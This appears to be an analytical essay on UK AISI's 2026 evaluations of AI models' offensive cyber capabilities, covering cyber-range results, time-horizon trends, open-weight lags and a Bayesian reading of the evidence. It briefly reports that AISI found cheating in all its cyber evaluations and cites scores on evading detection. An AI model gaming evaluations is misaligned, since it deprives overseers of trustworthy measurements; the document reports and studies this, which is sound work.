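OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provided much better evidence. In May, AISI reported that the model had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same count as Mythos Preview. AISI dates both models' jumps in capability to April, so OpenAI was at most about three weeks behind.

The equal counts don't show equal ability, because ten attempts leave a very wide margin of error. By then, AISI had also tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. By May, models from two developers had completed The Last Ones, but only Anthropic's had completed Cooling Tower.

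The same evaluator ran both models on the same test, so an unnoticed fault in the range could have helped them both. Cheating is also a concern, because the AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also stood out on a separate set of cyber tasks, which is somewhat reassuring, although cheating could have affected those results too.

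### How AISI measures cyber time horizons

AISI calls this separate set its narrow cyber suite. The tasks are self-contained, and each one requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI uses them to estimate time horizons:

1. It assigns each task the time a cyber expert would need. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
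2. It runs each model on the tasks in a simple agent harness, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. From the success rates, it estimates how long a task the model could complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date.

If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every T months, then after t months it is

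$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{t/T}$$

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored far above both trends.

The token limit makes results comparable over time, but it understates what the models can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allows 40 times as many tokens on its ranges and thinks performance would probably still improve beyond that. Newer models benefit most from extra tokens, so a fixed limit holds them back more than older models and may make progress look slower than it is. AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. Without the limit, though, models succeed so often on the narrow suite that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

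The suite also has too few long tasks, which causes the same difficulty even with the limit. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

AISI can estimate the length at which success falls to 80% only if it has tasks that a model sometimes fails, and it had almost none for these two models. Six tasks are also a very small sample. If a model could solve only 80% of all tasks this long, there would still be about a 26% chance that it could solve all six of AISI's. We can be fairly confident that both models were well above the earlier trend, but not about how far above or which was ahead.

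AISI also checked whether the earlier trend depended on any single model. It re-estimated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and the estimates stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to 7.6-fold and 5.3-fold growth a year. The check covers only the models before Mythos Preview, so it shows that the older trend was fairly stable but can't show whether a faster one had begun.

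METR's data on software tasks provide a partly independent comparison. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it, so including the model hardly changes the result. Both figures agree well with the earlier cyber trend.

### Whether progress had sped up

GPT-5.5's result was good evidence that the capability wasn't limited to Anthropic. It was much weaker evidence that progress had sped up, because GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's model came out in the same month. Their results show where the frontier was at roughly one date, and a change of pace only becomes clear from later measurements.

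Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old trend predicted a horizon of two hours for April and both models reached eight. If this was a one-off jump and the old doubling time of 4.7 months then resumed, the horizon six months later would be about 19 hours. If the doubling time had fallen to two months, the horizon would be 64 hours. The April results fit both possibilities equally well. It would also be hard to distinguish them with AISI's suite six months later, because both horizons are longer than its longest task.

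AISI therefore left the question open in May. A forecaster could reasonably have raised their estimate of how many developers had the capability without changing their estimate of how fast the frontier was moving.

### More developers by the summer

AISI published new results for The Last Ones in July. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the full simulation. If the capability had been peculiar to Anthropic, OpenAI wouldn't have taken the lead in about three months. But both models came so close to finishing that their order means little.

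In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) focused mainly on open-weight models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with older closed models on 70 tasks from the narrow suite, with five attempts per task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both models still did about as well as the same closed models when AISI used its full suite of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

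On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. AISI estimates that leading open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks overall, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's model did worse on the same cyber range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier for cyber tasks. DeepSeek therefore presumably trailed the frontier by more than seven months on that range, and AISI's upper figure may be too low for it.

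AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few ranges. AISI also can't tell from a model's progress why the model stalled. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan.

Open models took 4 to 7 months to match closed models from before April. AISI warned that this lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July, gave an early indication. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it jointly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated 12 August) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Four closed models had already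 finished it, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

Moonshot was therefore at least the third developer to complete the range, but its lag depends on the threshold. If the threshold is one completion in ten attempts, Moonshot reached it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It had not yet matched Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was about five months older. The leading American models were by then averaging 28.5.

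The average is the better guide, because one completion in ten attempts could easily be luck. A second test suggests that Kimi K3 was well behind. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get in developing working attacks from 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. NIST gives Kimi K3 a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

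Refusals don't seem to explain the gap. The evaluators turned off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks. By August, models from at least three developers could finish The Last Ones, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 wasn't at the same general level as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't plant a route to the goal. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity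 simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure problem.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect records, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more efficient. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would miss most of the improvement.

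A misconfiguration made the test easier than AISI had intended. The models began without login credentials, but they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external systems. Help Net Security also notes that the range had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack, and that AISI had turned off one Windows security feature. AISI plans to correct the misconfiguration and test models starting both inside and outside the network.

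The results are therefore evidence about attacks that start partway inside a network. The mistake can't explain why the two newer models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed if all three had the same advantage.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's own tests. Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On avoiding detection, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51%. These differences are much smaller than the jump from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy, partly because Sol's scores on the first two sets left little room for improvement.

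The length of the attack may also matter. Suppose a range has 30 stages and a model must pass them all. A model with a 90% chance of passing each stage would finish only about 4% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would finish about 74% of the time. A gain of nine percentage points on each stage can therefore look like a sudden new ability on the whole range.

Irregular's tests support the finding that Astra was better than Sol, but both are OpenAI models. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, unless the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

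### Other developers' missing results

The three models in AISI's Zero Energy report are all from OpenAI, so the report doesn't compare developers. Claude Mythos Preview's published results come from The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. Some coverage still treated Zero Energy as a comparison between developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI's report doesn't show it.

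A fair comparison would also need a newer Anthropic model. Claude Mythos 5.1 would have been a good choice because it launched in September, the same month as GPT-6 Astra. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. By October, AISI was again getting major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

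AISI expects to test other developers' models on Zero Energy in future. Until then, their results are unknown, and it would be wrong to count them as failures. AISI's director wrote that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out, so the model's absence from AISI's tests seems to have had little to do with how well it would have done.

### The speed question in December

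AISI was more confident in December that progress had accelerated. It called the pace since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI's failed forecasts are some of the best support for this view. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* adds that AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year and that progress still exceeded them. A forecast is useful evidence because nobody can adjust it afterward to fit the result. This one is somewhat weaker evidence, however, because the misconfiguration made the range easier than AISI had intended.

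The results since April make it less likely that the jump was a one-off. If it had been, the old pace should have resumed and the forecasts should have caught up. But the new pace is still hard to measure, because AISI doesn't use its ranges to estimate time horizons, and two ranges of unknown relative difficulty aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has nevertheless based a forecast on the earlier lag. Help Net Security quotes its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that open models trail by 4 to 6 months, so open models comparable to Astra will probably arrive during 2027. Astra was released in September, so that lag would put them between January and March. The forecast assumes that open models will follow this year's jumps as quickly as they followed earlier progress. Kimi K3 was still behind Mythos Preview after three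 months, which is consistent with a lag of 4 to 6 months but also with a longer one.

### How much each result should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh a match by a second developer against another success by the first. It multiplies the odds before a result by how much more likely the result is under one reading than under the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{shared}\mid E)}{P(\text{peculiar}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{peculiar})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{shared})}{P(E\mid \text{peculiar})}$$

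E is the new result. "Shared" means other developers' comparable models have reached about the same level, and "peculiar" means they haven't. The table starts from even odds, and all its probabilities are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| New result | Probability if shared | Probability if peculiar | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second developer's model promptly matches the first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% |
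| An evaluator promptly tests a second developer's model, and it falls short | 0.40 | 0.90 | 31% |
| A second model from the first developer succeeds | 0.90 | 0.85 | 51% |
| Nobody tests another developer's model, for unrelated reasons | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |

The first row resembles GPT-5.5's result. Under the peculiar reading, GPT-5.5 could have matched Mythos Preview only through luck or a fault in the test. The assumed values are reasonable for a test of this size. A model with a true success rate of 30% has a 62% chance of succeeding at least three times in ten attempts, while a model with a true rate of 10% has only a 7% chance.

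But a fault that helped both models would make a match more likely even if the first result were peculiar to one developer. A second developer might also have the capability but no model ready to test, which would make a match less likely even if the capability were shared. If the probability of a match were 0.5 for a shared capability and 0.2 for a peculiar result, instead of 0.6 and 0.1, a match would raise the probability that the capability is shared from 50% to only 71%.

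GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy belongs in the third row. GPT-6 Astra had already solved the range, so we would expect its successor to solve it too, whether or not Anthropic's and Google's models could. The second success is good evidence that OpenAI's result is repeatable, but it barely changes the probability that other developers have reached the same level.

Someone might still start above 50% on whether several developers have reached the level needed to solve Zero Energy, because OpenAI matched Anthropic so quickly on The Last Ones. If they started at 70%, GPT-6.2 Astra's success would raise the probability only to 71%. If AISI then promptly tested a comparable Anthropic or Google model, a success would raise it to about 94%, and a failure would lower it to about 52%. A failure by an older model such as Claude Mythos 5 would be much weaker evidence. We would expect Mythos 5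 to fail whether or not several developers have reached that level, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones and still couldn't solve Zero Energy.
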